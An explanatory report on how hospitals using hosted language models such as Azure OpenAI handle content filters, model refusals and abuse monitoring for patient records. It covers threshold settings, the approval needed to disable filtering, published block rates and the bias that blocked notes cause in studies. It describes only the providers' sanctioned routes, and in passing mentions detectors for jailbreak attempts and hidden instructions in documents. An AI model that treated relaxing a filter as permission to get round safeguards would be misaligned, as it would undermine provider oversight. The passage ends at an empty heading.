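# Disabling Provider Content Filters for Protected Health Information in Language Model Deployments

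## What happens when a patient record is sent to a hosted language model

A hosted language model runs on the computers of a technology company, the provider, and its users reach it over a network. Hospitals and clinical research groups use such models to summarise notes, draft replies to patients and turn free text into structured data. The provider adds safety controls. One blocks text about violence, sex or self-harm. Another looks for customers who misuse the service, and may keep copies of what they send. Both cause problems with patient records. The first can block ordinary clinical writing, which often describes injuries and anatomy, and any copies kept by the second contain what patients told their doctors in confidence. Some hospitals therefore ask the provider to relax one or both controls.

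The main health privacy law in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) administers. *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, from HHS, uses the term protected health information (PHI) for medical records and other individually identifiable health information. The rule applies to health plans, to clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and to hospitals, doctors and others who give care and carry out certain transactions electronically. The law calls these "covered entities". Health lawyers often call a hospital a "provider", but in this report the word always means the company that runs the model.

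### From the ward to the provider

Suppose a hospital team has treated a woman for an overdose and is sending her home. Her discharge note gives her name, date of birth and record number, the drugs she took, what she told the psychiatrist and the plan for follow-up. A hospital doctor wants a short version for the patient's family doctor. The hospital's software copies the note from the electronic record and puts an instruction in front of it. The software sends the instruction and note together to the language model as the prompt, and the model returns text called the completion.

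*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes how researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write summaries from records at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The model ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the researchers reached it over a private network connection from inside a secure data environment.

The hospital decides how much of the note to send. De-identification means removing or replacing the details that identify a patient, whether directly, such as record numbers, or indirectly, such as postcodes, to a defined legal or statistical standard. At Imperial, names and dates were removed before the researchers saw any text. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, the researchers used pattern-matching software to strip names, birth dates and record numbers from lung-disease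 notes, then sent the rest without full de-identification. The children's hospital in *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* sent PHI unaltered over an encrypted connection. Encryption protects a note in transit but doesn't hide it from the provider's service, which has to work on readable text.

Before it leaves the hospital, the prompt may pass through a gateway, a hospital-run service that carries all staff requests to language models and lets the hospital log and check them. The lung-disease researchers used two gateways at Stanford Health Care, which forwarded requests to models on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The company that runs a model is often not the one that trained it, as in this case, and the hospital has to get its controls and contract from the company that runs it. For example, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud and states that customers'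 prompts there are not available to OpenAI.

Once the note arrives, the provider has a legal role. The law firm Mintz, in *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), quoted the department's position that a cloud company is a "business associate" of a covered organisation if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits electronic PHI for that organisation. HIPAA allows hospitals to share PHI with such contractors because most hospitals do not do all of their work alone, as HHS's *Business Associates* explains. According to HHS, the contract between them, called a business associate agreement (BAA), must specify what the contractor may do with PHI, require safeguards, and oblige the contractor to report any use outside its terms.

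European data protection law requires a similar contract, called a data-processing agreement, between the organization that decides how and why to use personal data and the company that processes the data for it. Microsoft's version is its Data Protection Addendum.

### Inside the provider's service

The prompt then goes through the content filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter as a group of classifiers, programs separate from the language model, that score the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a score for the overdose note reaches the blocking threshold, the hospital's software receives an error code instead of a summary. Otherwise the model writes its answer, and the classifiers score that too. A blocked answer comes back empty or cut short, with a marker that gives the content filter as the reason. If the filter is down or too slow,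 the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message inside the response. Microsoft now sells the filter under the name Guardrails.

All this happens while the doctor waits, and Microsoft does not store prompts or completions for filtering. Microsoft also describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that no prompt or completion stays in the model after it has answered. If the provider keeps a copy of the note, it does so elsewhere in the service, either to detect misuse or, for some features, to let the user continue a conversation. OpenAI calls data saved to continue a conversation "application state" and lists it separately from its misuse logs.

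Those logs are part of abuse monitoring, the provider's search for patterns of misuse in a customer's traffic. Unlike the content filter, which judges one prompt or completion at a time, abuse monitoring covers many. Microsoft counts how often its classifiers find harmful content and how severe it is, and looks for signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get round the safety rules. The counts are based on safety signals, which are labels or scores for the suspected kind of misuse, without the text that caused them. A label such as "self-harm, medium" doesn't show that the text came from a psychiatric ward, so a hospital that sends a hundred overdose notes in a week could look, from the labels alone, like a customer with a persistent interest in self-harm.

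Settling doubtful cases requires examining the text itself. Much of this review is automated, but the model provider's staff may also read stored prompts and completions that the system has flagged as possible misuse, which could include the discharge note.

The completion returns to the ward, where the doctor checks it against the record. The hospital may keep its own copy of the exchange, as the children's hospital did in an encrypted database, so a log can exist even if the provider promises to retain nothing.

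### Four controls that share a name

Two more controls complete the picture, and neither is a content filter, though people often call them that.

The model itself may refuse a request whatever the filter's settings, because developers train language models to decline certain requests. In the Microsoft training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, learners try prompts that can trigger the filter or a refusal. When they ask for help with a getaway from a bank robbery, the filter may return an error. When they ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, the filter may let the request through, but the model may "self-censor" because of its training. In the hospital's logs, a block produces an error code or a marker, whereas a refusal usually looks like any other completion, with a polite sentence or two in place of the summary, so software that counts only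 errors will miss it.

Identifier masking tools carry out all or part of de-identification. They mask details that identify the patient, while the content filter responds to the note's subject matter. The filter may therefore still flag a note about an overdose after every name has been removed.

| Control | What it sees | What it stores | Who can change it | What changing it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
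| Model refusal | The prompt, and the answer as the model writes it | Nothing | The developer, through training; a hospital can reword the request or choose another model | The model answers requests that it used to decline |
| Content filter | Each prompt and each completion, in real time | Nothing, for the purpose of filtering | The hospital adjusts thresholds; switching off needs the provider's approval | Text that the filter used to block gets through; storage and human review carry on |
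| Abuse monitoring | Patterns across a customer's requests, and samples of the text behind them | Possibly prompts and completions, for human review | The provider, if it approves the hospital's application | The provider stops keeping text for human review; automated screening may carry on, and so does the content filter |
| Identifier masking | The note, usually before it leaves the hospital | Whatever the hospital decides to keep | The hospital | With masking off, names and numbers reach the provider; blocking of clinical text hardly changes |

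The middle two rows follow Microsoft's arrangements, and other providers draw the lines a little differently.

The four are easily confused under the name "the filter", partly because two of them share machinery. The classifiers that block text also supply the signals for abuse monitoring. Research papers confuse them too. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes Azure's "content filtering and abuse monitoring mechanisms" together as classifiers that check inputs and outputs, which is accurate only for the content filter. *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (2024) lists Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training its models to follow written principles, as an approach to "content filtering", although it works largely by shaping the model's own behaviour.

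The terminology for masking tools adds to the confusion. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) named their de-identification software for clinical notes *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, though it does not screen for violence or self-harm. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* includes the removal of identifiers among "guardrails", a word Microsoft also uses for its content filter. Microsoft puts the detection of personal information in the same list of risks as hate and violence, and a hospital could easily mistake that feature for a masking tool. According to Microsoft's documentation, it is off by default and works on completions, so it does not remove a patient's name from the note sent to the model.

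### Two reasons to switch something off

The first reason is that the content filter may block text that the work needs. *MedAlign* (2023), which tested models on questions about medical records, reports that a harmless remark about an infant's trouble with breastfeeding triggered Azure's filter. A study of suicide risk or sexual assault can hardly avoid language that might trigger it too, and rewording the notes would alter the evidence.

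The second concern is privacy, because abuse monitoring may let people outside the hospital read the record. The hospital may not want that or may have no right to permit it, and Microsoft lists both as grounds for applying to change the monitoring. The restriction may come from a data use agreement rather than HIPAA. PhysioNet, an archive of medical research data, forbids researchers to share MIMIC, a widely used set of hospital records, with third parties, even though its curators have already removed identifiers. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told researchers who wanted to use Azure to opt out of human review. Its later notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), recommends locally run models and, for anyone who uses a cloud service, asks for no retention, no training on the data and no human review.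 Neither the opt-out nor that list of conditions requires changing the content filter.

Providers offer two main privacy settings. Under modified abuse monitoring, the provider does not log customer content for human review, though automated screening may continue. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no prompts or completions after answering, apart from stated exceptions. Neither setting stops the content filter from blocking notes, and switching off the filter does not change who may read the records. Microsoft has a separate application form for each change, so a hospital that needs both must submit both forms.

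When researchers write that "filters were disabled", they may mean the content filter or the provider's abuse monitoring. More careful authors name the control. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) states that the team applied for and received modified abuse monitoring, and that under this setting the provider's staff do not read the model's inputs or outputs. *CliMB* (2024), which describes a tool for building clinical prediction models, states that the developers' exception prevents both human review and storage of the prompt history. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a hospital study, reports that human review by third parties such as Microsoft "is disabled". All three statements concern monitoring and would be true even if the content filter were still at its default setting.

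The vaguer phrase leaves unclear which control the researchers changed, and the difference affects both the patients and the findings. If they turned off the content filter, the model's output went through one fewer check, and the provider may still have kept the notes. If they changed only the monitoring, the notes were better protected from the provider's staff, but the filter may still have blocked some of them. The blocked notes would come disproportionately from patients like the woman with the overdose, so if the researchers dropped those notes without reporting it, their results would make the ward's patients seem healthier than they were.

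## Why content filters block clinical text, and how their settings are changed

A doctor's note about an overdose reaches the content filter as plain text. Nothing in it proves that a doctor wrote it, and it covers the same subject as messages the filter is meant to block. The filter blocks the note if the provider's classifiers rate its wording at or above the severity threshold the hospital has set.

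### How the filter grades a note

Azure's classifiers rate a note separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each as safe, low, medium or high severity. A severe enough rating in any category blocks the note. Microsoft says that in a chat-style request, the filter checks the latest user message for these harms, which is where hospital software would normally put the note. Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages, so a hospital that writes notes in Dutch or Arabic has more testing to do.

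The level definitions largely explain why the filter catches clinical text. Microsoft rates medical text about self-harm as safe. It rates personal experiences of self-harm as low, including those of people seeking professional help, and personal experiences of suicide, or wishes for it, as medium. The woman's note fits all three descriptions because it is a medical document about a patient who is receiving help after trying to kill herself. The high level covers text that gives methods of suicide, and a careful psychiatric history records the method, the number of tablets and whether the patient left a letter.

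Microsoft's sexual content category also overlaps with clinical text. It covers language about "anatomical organs and genitals". Microsoft rates medicine as safe but "medical prescriptions and diagnosis" as low severity. The high level includes detailed descriptions of rape and any potential reference to sex with a minor. By these definitions, a routine gynaecology letter should pass, but a report on a sexual assault or a child-protection assessment contains the material that Microsoft ranks as most severe. In the violence category, medicine is again safe, a personal experience of violence is low, and a graphic depiction of violence or death is medium. Microsoft grades images on a separate scale, where surgical wounds are safe, autopsies are medium and graphic injuries are high, so a trauma department's photographs could fall into all three levels.

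The classifiers have to infer the medical setting from the words, and clinical notes are often terse. Microsoft advises customers who get an unexpected grade to check whether the text lacks context that would change its meaning. None of the four categories covers clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

### Thresholds, labels and approval

Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium in all four categories, for both prompts and completions, so the filter blocks anything graded medium or high. Customers can change the threshold for each category and set different thresholds for prompts and completions.

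| Setting for a category | What the filter blocks | Does Microsoft have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Text graded low, medium or high | No |
| Medium (the default) | Text graded medium or high | No |
| High | Only text graded high | No |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but the response carries the grades | Yes |
| Off | Nothing | Yes |

Microsoft's current documentation has the labels for its filter settings reversed. It lists the low setting as "least restrictive" and the high setting as "most restrictive", although the same table shows that low flags the most text and high the least. An older Microsoft page correctly lists the setting that blocks all three levels as the strictest. A hospital that wants fewer blocked notes therefore needs the high setting. If it relied on the labels and chose low, more notes would be blocked than under the default.

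The error for a blocked prompt includes the category that triggered the block. Blocked completions are harder to handle if the software displays the answer as the model writes it, because a doctor may see the first half of a summary before the classifiers block a passage. The software has to check the marker at the end of the response to detect that the rest is missing.

In annotate-only mode, the classifiers still grade the text, but the filter doesn't block it. The response includes the category, the severity and a true-or-false field that records whether the filter blocked anything. A hospital could use these labels to choose which answers a clinician should check, or to count how many notes the default filter would have blocked. Some of these labels are available without approval, because the service can also return them for text that passes under an ordinary threshold. With the threshold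 at High, for example, the hospital gets labels for low- and medium-severity text, and only high-severity text is blocked.

Annotate-only mode does not work for agents, which are systems that let a model carry out several steps and use other software. For agents, Microsoft offers only the option to label and block. An agent uses the model's filter settings unless someone assigns it its own. A hospital that relaxed the filter on its model and later built an agent on top could therefore find clinical text blocked again.

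Only customers and partners that are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply to turn the filter partly or fully off. A large hospital group may well have an account team, but a small clinic or a university laboratory with an ordinary subscription may meet neither condition, and then it cannot apply, however strong its clinical reasons. Without approval, a customer can change the settings of the controls for the four harm categories but cannot delete the controls.

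Microsoft does not publish a checklist of what a hospital must show, but a thread on its support forum, *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), gives some indication. Müller, a developer of transcription software for psychologists and psychiatrists, asked for a full exemption from the self-harm category. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company's reviewers generally look for a signed BAA, checks on clinicians' identity, audit logs, a process for patient consent and secure storage. The reply is not policy, but it suggests that the reviewers' main concern is who can reach the unfiltered model.

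In 2025, Google let customers of its Gemini models choose a blocking threshold for each harm category, including no blocking. Azure customers start with a filter and need permission to remove it, but customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, started without that kind of filter. To add one, they created a guardrail, chose a strength for each category and attached the guardrail to their requests. Providers revise these settings often, so a hospital choosing a provider should check the current documentation for the exact model it plans to use.

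### How often the filter blocks clinical text

The highest published figure for clinical prompts blocked by a content filter comes from *MedAlign*, a 2023 paper. *MedAlign* paired 303 instructions, which clinicians had written as they might for an assistant, with real patient records whose identifying details had been replaced with invented ones. It then submitted them to GPT-4 on Azure. The content filter prevented an answer to 44 of the 303 instructions (14.5%) in at least one version of the set-up.

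The questions were often harmless. When one clinician asked, "Has she ever been on a statin before?", the reply was a filter error because the filter had also checked the patient's record. The researchers suspected that descriptions of anatomy triggered the filter, and gave a remark about breastfeeding as a typical example, "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue".

The study tested three versions of GPT-4. The first received up to 32,000 tokens of the record at once (a token is a word or part of a word). The second worked through the whole record in chunks of about 30,000 tokens and revised its answer after each. The third received only about 2,000 tokens. The researchers first counted a blocked answer as wrong, then scored the models again without the 44 affected questions. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

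| How GPT-4 received the record | Correct, all 303 questions | Correct, without the 44 | Implied number correct among the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 tokens at once | 60.1% | 69.9% | About 1 |
| Whole record, in chunks | 65.0% | 68.3% | About 20 |
| About 2,000 tokens | 51.8% | 52.5% | About 21 |

The version that processed a long stretch of the record at once failed on nearly all of the 44 questions. The version given very little of the record answered about half of them correctly, probably because a short extract seldom contained a phrase that triggered the filter. Chunking helped because, when the filter blocked one chunk, the model could keep the answer it had formed from the others. The 14.5% figure therefore describes long prompts drawn from long records, more than 80% of which exceeded 32,000 tokens, and does not apply to single notes.

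The rate for single notes was much lower in an American study of emergency departments. Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, tested whether software could tell from a note that a patient had been in jail or prison. They hand-labelled 1,000 notes from ten emergency departments, all containing words such as "jail" or "parole", and sent 200 of them to GPT-4 on Azure. The content filter prevented a usable answer for three notes (1.5%), which the researchers left out of the results.

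The researchers decided against cutting the offending words from the three notes because those words might be evidence of incarceration. Leaving the notes out did little harm in this case. GPT-4 identified every incarcerated patient in the notes it processed, a sensitivity of 100%. Judging by the other models' error counts, about 112 of the 200 notes recorded incarceration. If all three missing notes were among them and each counted as a miss, sensitivity would still be about 97%.

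The newest counts come from the US National Institutes of Health. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether each of 380 notes showed each of 29 conditions (11,020 prompts per model). The number of prompts without a usable answer was 38 (0.3%) for GPT-4o on Azure, and 6 and 33 for two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Amazon Bedrock. It was 94 for GPT-4, but 87 of those involved three notes that were too long for the model, and the researchers' software could not read the other seven answers as yes or no.

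These numbers are an imperfect guide to blocking. The researchers counted filter blocks, refusals, empty answers and unreadable answers together as missing. They also sent each note 29 times, once per condition, so a note that always triggered the filter would produce 29 missing answers. GPT-4o's 38 missing answers could have come from between two and 38 notes, or 0.5% to 10% of the total. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the hosted models it tested date from 2023 and 2024.

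Two other papers from 2026 show that the problem persists, but neither reports how common it is. When researchers at Imperial College Healthcare began generating discharge summaries, Azure's default filter blocked prompts that it classified as violent. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that they solved this with a custom moderation configuration, but it gives neither the number of blocked prompts nor the new settings. The filter may still have been on, since any Azure customer can create a custom configuration by raising a threshold.

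The second paper, *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026), describes ASTRA, a tool that checks conversations between a user and an AI therapist for eight kinds of risk, such as thoughts of self-harm or a therapist who flirts. ASTRA runs on an OpenAI model in Azure. The team replaced the default filter with a custom policy "permitting violent and risk-related language". That wording could mean a higher threshold, annotate-only mode or a filter that is partly off, and the paper doesn't specify which.

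ASTRA could hardly have worked under a filter that blocked such text, because the conversations it had to flag were the ones most likely to be blocked. Under the custom policy, it correctly identified the presence or absence of user self-harm in all 100 test conversations. But licensed clinicians had written those conversations for the study, so they contained no patient data. The team also did not run ASTRA under the default filter for comparison. The study is evidence that a hospital may need to relax the filter to build a safety tool, but it does not show how much.

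Developers' complaints give examples of these blocks in daily work but can't establish how often they occur. Müller reported in November 2025 that Azure reliably blocked phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions". Psychiatrists have to record this information, and both phrases may describe a patient who is not suicidal. A month later, Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, described an agent that turned recorded appointments into structured notes. He had set the self-harm category to its lowest blocking level, but some runs still stopped before finishing.

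### How missing notes distort a study

Even a block rate of one or two per cent can matter. The two calculations below show why, using round figures chosen for illustration.

Even a low block rate per note segment can affect many long records. Suppose the filter blocks 1.5% of segments and a patient's record has ten. If each segment runs the same risk independently, the chance that all ten get through is 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%, so about 14% of records would lose at least one segment. In real records the blocks would cluster, because a patient with one note about self-harm probably has several. Clustering reduces the number of records affected, but each of them loses more, and they belong to the patients with the most sensitive histories.

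The second calculation concerns a study that measures how common self-harm is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes record self-harm, a true prevalence of 10%. If the filter blocks 20% of those notes and 1% of the other 900, the researchers lose 20 self-harm notes and 9 others, leaving 80 self-harm notes among 971. They measure a prevalence of about 8.2%, nearly a fifth below the true figure, although the filter removed fewer than 3% of the notes.

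If the study had lost 29 notes at random, about three of them would have recorded self-harm, and the measured prevalence would have stayed close to 10%. The general formula makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *a* the share of self-harm notes that the filter blocks and *b* the share of other notes that it blocks. Then:

measured prevalence = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

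When *a* equals *b*, the result is *p*. The random loss leaves a smaller study with less precise estimates, which researchers can make up for by collecting more notes. A larger sample does not correct the error that arises when *a* is larger than *b*. A study of 100,000 notes with the same block rates would also estimate 8.2%, and its narrower margin of error would make that wrong figure look more reliable.

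Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself. Content filters tend to produce such data because they block text by subject matter, which is often what the study measures. The direction of the error is not always easy to predict. If the filter also blocks "suicidal thoughts denied", as Müller found, the study loses patients whom a doctor asked about suicide and who said no. It would then underestimate how often doctors ask, and might overestimate or underestimate the prevalence of suicidal thoughts.

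Filtering also distorts comparisons. Two hospitals with the same number of self-harm patients will seem to differ if doctors at one write out what happened and doctors at the other use abbreviations that the classifiers miss. If the provider changes its classifiers partway through a study, the effect could look like a change in the patients.

Missing answers also change how good a model appears. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, compared three chatbots on 192 real questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic, all of which the clinic's nurses had answered correctly. The chatbot that the researchers built on Azure left 24 of these unanswered. It declined them because they went beyond the clinic information and treatment guidelines to which the researchers had restricted it, not because of the content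 filter.

The study is useful because the researchers reported results with and without the 24 questions. Reviewers judged 69.3% of the Azure chatbot's answers correct over all 192 questions, and 79.2% without the 24. Its nearest competitor went from 85.2% to 83.9%, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. *MedAlign* shows a similar effect with real filter blocks. GPT-4 with chunked records ranked first when blocked answers counted as wrong, but GPT-4 with a single long prompt overtook it when the researchers excluded those answers.

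Both ways of scoring are legitimate, but they measure different things. The lower figure better reflects how the service would perform, because a caller who gets no answer has not been helped. The higher figure is closer to what the model can do when it is able to answer. If a paper reports only the higher figure and omits the number of excluded cases, readers cannot calculate the lower one.

### Remedies short of switching the filter off

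A hospital that loses notes to the filter can try several things before it asks Microsoft to switch the filter off. The simplest is to raise the threshold to High, which needs no approval and should let through text graded medium. Microsoft's definition of medium includes personal experiences of suicide, so this change may be enough for the overdose note. It will not reliably help a sexual assault service or a child-protection team, because much of what they write meets the definition of high. Elhanafy's agent seems to have had the same problem, since he traced its incomplete runs to patients who triggered the high level of a category.

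The hospital can relax the filter for only some requests. Azure lets customers specify a custom filter setting in each request, which overrides the general setting for that request alone. The hospital could send psychiatry notes with the threshold at High and keep the default for everything else, although the override does not work for requests that contain images. The hospital can also relax the filter on prompts but not on completions. This suits a study in which the model answers yes or no, because those answers contain nothing to block, but it works less well for the discharge summary, since an accurate summary of an overdose note also mentions the overdose.

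Splitting the record into parts, as *MedAlign* did, limits how much is lost when the filter blocks one of them, but the model then answers from an incomplete record. If the blocked part held the psychiatric history, the summary may read smoothly yet omit the most important fact about the patient. Splitting can also separate a sentence from the text that identified it as medical, so the filter might rate it as more harmful. The method is safe only if the software records which parts were blocked and adds a warning to the answer.

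The forum moderator who answered Müller suggested two ways to change the text. The first was to add a label at the top identifying the note as a psychiatric document by an authenticated clinician. This does not damage the note, but the moderator warned that it might not work. The second was to send only redacted or clinician-approved sections. The objection Huang and colleagues raised applies here, because the redacted words may be the ones that matter.

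For research, the easiest remedy is to count the blocked notes and have a person read them. In the example above, the filter blocked 29 of 1,000 notes. If the researchers report that number, readers can work out that the true prevalence is between 8.0%, if none of the 29 recorded self-harm, and 10.9%, if all of them did. If someone labels the 29 by hand, the researchers can recover the correct figure of 10% without changing the filter. This becomes impractical when the filter blocks thousands of notes. It also helps less on a ward, where a doctor who has to write the blocked summaries by hand loses the benefit of the tool for the patients with the most difficult histories.

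Annotate-only mode is the strongest alternative to switching the filter off, though it also requires approval. It solves the problem of missing notes just as completely, because it blocks nothing. The hospital also keeps the grades, so it can still notice if the model produces something violent or sexual that was not in the record. The added delay is small. Microsoft estimates that its filter controls add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check text. A hospital that has to apply for approval anyway has little reason to ask for the filter to be switched off instead, unless it uses agents, which do not support annotate-only mode.

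The case for turning off blocking entirely is therefore strong only when three conditions are met. The work must depend on text that the filter grades as high severity, such as accounts of rape, child abuse or methods of suicide. The only users must be clinicians or researchers who already have access to that text, and there must be too many blocked notes for people to handle by hand. The case is weaker for a chatbot that talks to patients, because the filter on completions is one of the safeguards against giving a vulnerable person a harmful answer. The hospital could still relax the filter on patients' messages, so that they can describe what happened to them, and keep it on for the model's replies.

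Before applying to disable the filters, a hospital can test whether raising the threshold to High is enough. It can send a sample of notes from psychiatry, emergency medicine and gynaecology through a test deployment at that setting, and count the errors and the labels. The hospital doesn't need to apply if nearly all the notes get through, and otherwise it can use the counts to support its application. The test notes are still patient records and need the same protection as any others.

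A hospital that turns off content filters should leave on the controls that detect attempts to manipulate the model. Azure treats these separately from the four harm categories, and they have little to do with whether a note mentions suicide. One detects users' attempts to get around the model's instructions and is on by default for prompts. Another, which the customer has to turn on, detects instructions hidden in documents, so it is useful to a hospital that feeds outside letters and scanned forms to a model.

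Some notes will still get no answer because the model itself may refuse. When the National Institutes of Health ran the older Llama 2 models on its own computers, without a provider's filter, about 31% of their answers were missing. Mukherjee and colleagues counted both refusals and unreadable answers as missing, so this figure overstates refusals. When they treated missing answers as wrong, one Llama 2 model's score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 45.4% to 17.9%, but the scores of most of the 46 models changed by less than one percentage point. A hospital's software should record refusals separately from filter blocks, so that the hospital doesn't apply to change a filter setting when the model itself refused.

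## How abuse monitoring can expose records to provider staff, and what turning it off changes

Abuse monitoring continues when the content filter is switched off, and the provider's staff may read a hospital's notes as part of it. Microsoft publishes the most detailed account of this process of any large provider.

### From a classifier's grade to a human reader

On Azure, Microsoft scores each customer's traffic for possible abuse, based on the classifiers' grades and any evidence of intent. If the system finds signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and completions for review. Text that the classifiers flag as harmful can also go into the sample without a suspicious pattern, so a hospital's first note about an overdose could be selected.

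By default, an AI model reviews the sample to check whether the flag was right. Microsoft does not store prompts or completions for this step or use them to train models. A person may review the sample instead if the automated review has low confidence in a complex case or is unavailable.

Microsoft stores the text for human review, keeping each customer's data logically separate and in the geography where the customer set up the service. The text is stored in that geography even for "global" deployments, which may process a prompt in any region where Microsoft runs the model.

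Only authorised Microsoft employees may read the stored text, and only if the system has flagged it or linked it to a possible pattern of abuse. They work on secured computers, need a team manager's approval for access, and look up individual requests by ID number, which should stop them from browsing a hospital's traffic. A reviewer confirms or corrects the classifiers' output.

If Microsoft concludes that a customer has abused the service, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the abuse is severe, happens again or goes unaddressed.

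These controls limit who can open the overdose note, but a reviewer who opens it sees whatever the hospital sent. Microsoft describes no step that removes names first. Reviewers for services deployed in the European Economic Area (EEA) work there. Microsoft gives no such assurance for the United Kingdom, which is outside the EEA, so a London hospital cannot assume that its reviewers are in the UK.

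Azure's abuse monitoring has changed since hospitals began using its language models. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) quoted Microsoft's rule that it stored all prompts and completions for up to 30 days unless it had approved a customer to turn monitoring off. In November 2024, Microsoft added automated review by AI models to its description of the monitoring. Three months later, Simon (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether the 30-day rule still applied, and a moderator replied that it did (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

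Microsoft's current privacy documentation gives no retention period for the human-review store. In it, Microsoft no longer describes storing everything, but does not promise to store only flagged text. A hospital that relies on a privacy assessment from 2023 should therefore ask Microsoft in writing what it stores and for how long.

### Why clinical notes may attract more review

Microsoft says that sending a large volume of content graded as high severity makes a high abuse score more likely. A psychiatric ward may send such content every day, though ordinary clinical traffic should at least not include repeated attempts to bypass the safety rules.

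The automated reviewer may clear many of these notes, because it reads the text and a discharge note is fairly easy to recognise. But it passes the complex cases to people, and these could well include a child-protection report or an account of a sexual assault.

No provider publishes the rate at which its staff read patient records. A simple formula shows how much depends on the missing numbers:

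prompts read by staff = *N* × *f* × *s* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of prompts the hospital sends, *f* the share that the system flags, *s* the share of flagged prompts that Microsoft samples, and *h* the share of the sample that reaches a person. Suppose a hospital sends a million prompts a year. If *f* is 1%, *s* is 1% and *h* is 5%, staff read five prompts. If the rates are 5%, 10% and 20%, they read 1,000. These rates are invented, but nothing Microsoft has published rules out either result.

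The hospital can estimate *f* for each department from the labels that the content filter attaches to responses. Only Microsoft knows *s* and *h*.

Relaxing the content filter probably doesn't reduce the chance of staff review, because the classifiers still grade the text and their grades still count towards the abuse score. It could even raise the score, because the model then answers prompts that the filter used to block, and the classifiers grade those answers too. A hospital that asks Microsoft to turn off blocking for its psychiatric notes should therefore consider abuse monitoring at the same time.

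### What modified abuse monitoring removes on Azure

Modified abuse monitoring ends both the human review and the storage that supports it. Customers who can apply to switch off the content filter can also apply for modified abuse monitoring, although Microsoft may set stricter criteria for some advanced models.

Microsoft can still run AI models over the hospital's prompts and completions as they pass through the service. If those models find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the hospital's access. It may also ask the hospital to turn human review back on, to reduce the risk that Microsoft will slow down or suspend the account later. A hospital that has no right to let Microsoft's staff read its records would have to refuse and accept that risk.

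Microsoft warns that without human review, detection of abuse "may be less accurate". The system could miss real misuse, such as someone using a stolen password to generate harmful text, and it could also raise more false alarms. A human reviewer could see that a run of overdose notes came from a psychiatric ward and correct the classifiers, but under the modified setting nobody at Microsoft reads the notes. The hospital has to explain them itself, so it needs its own record of what it sent. Microsoft advises customers to be ready to respond to a notice to avoid an interruption.

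Abuse detection can interrupt service. Le (2026), a developer using free start-up credits, complained on Microsoft's forum of being unable to deploy any model for several days. A moderator confirmed that Azure's abuse detection had temporarily blocked the account's resource. A start-up can probably wait, but a ward that relies on a model for its discharge summaries would need another way to write them.

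Turning off abuse monitoring also leaves the content filter on. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes a University of Illinois Chicago project that had approval for modified abuse monitoring when it sent text from the MIMIC hospital records to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on Azure. Because of content filtering, the service still returned no response for 11 cases, though retrying usually worked. The model itself refused another eight cases, and those refusals persisted.

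Modified abuse monitoring does not cover everything Azure stores, because some features need to save text to work. The Responses API, a common way for software to hold a conversation with a model, saves message history, and batch processing stores the files a customer uploads. Microsoft encrypts this data and keeps it in the customer's own part of Azure, and the customer can delete it at any time. This is a smaller privacy risk than review by provider staff, but the text is still on the provider's computers.

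Under Microsoft's terms for preview services, which it releases for testing, employees may review data that has triggered its automated systems unless the preview's documentation or terms explicitly rule this out. A hospital's approval may therefore not extend to a preview model, which needs a separate check.

#### Checking that the setting is on

The hospital can check its approval in a few minutes. An administrator signs in to the Azure portal, selects the subscription that contains the model, opens the resource's overview page and clicks "JSON View", which displays the settings as text. If Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring, the list of capabilities includes this entry:

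```
"name": "ContentLogging",
"value": "false"
```

The "ContentLogging" entry appears only when storage is off, so the administrator will not see it set to "true" when storage is on. The administrator can also run the check from Azure's command-line tool, which makes it easy to repeat on a schedule.

Approval applies to a single subscription, so a hospital with several should check each. The value does not show whether the content filter is on or whether another feature is saving conversations.

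### How other providers handle the same data

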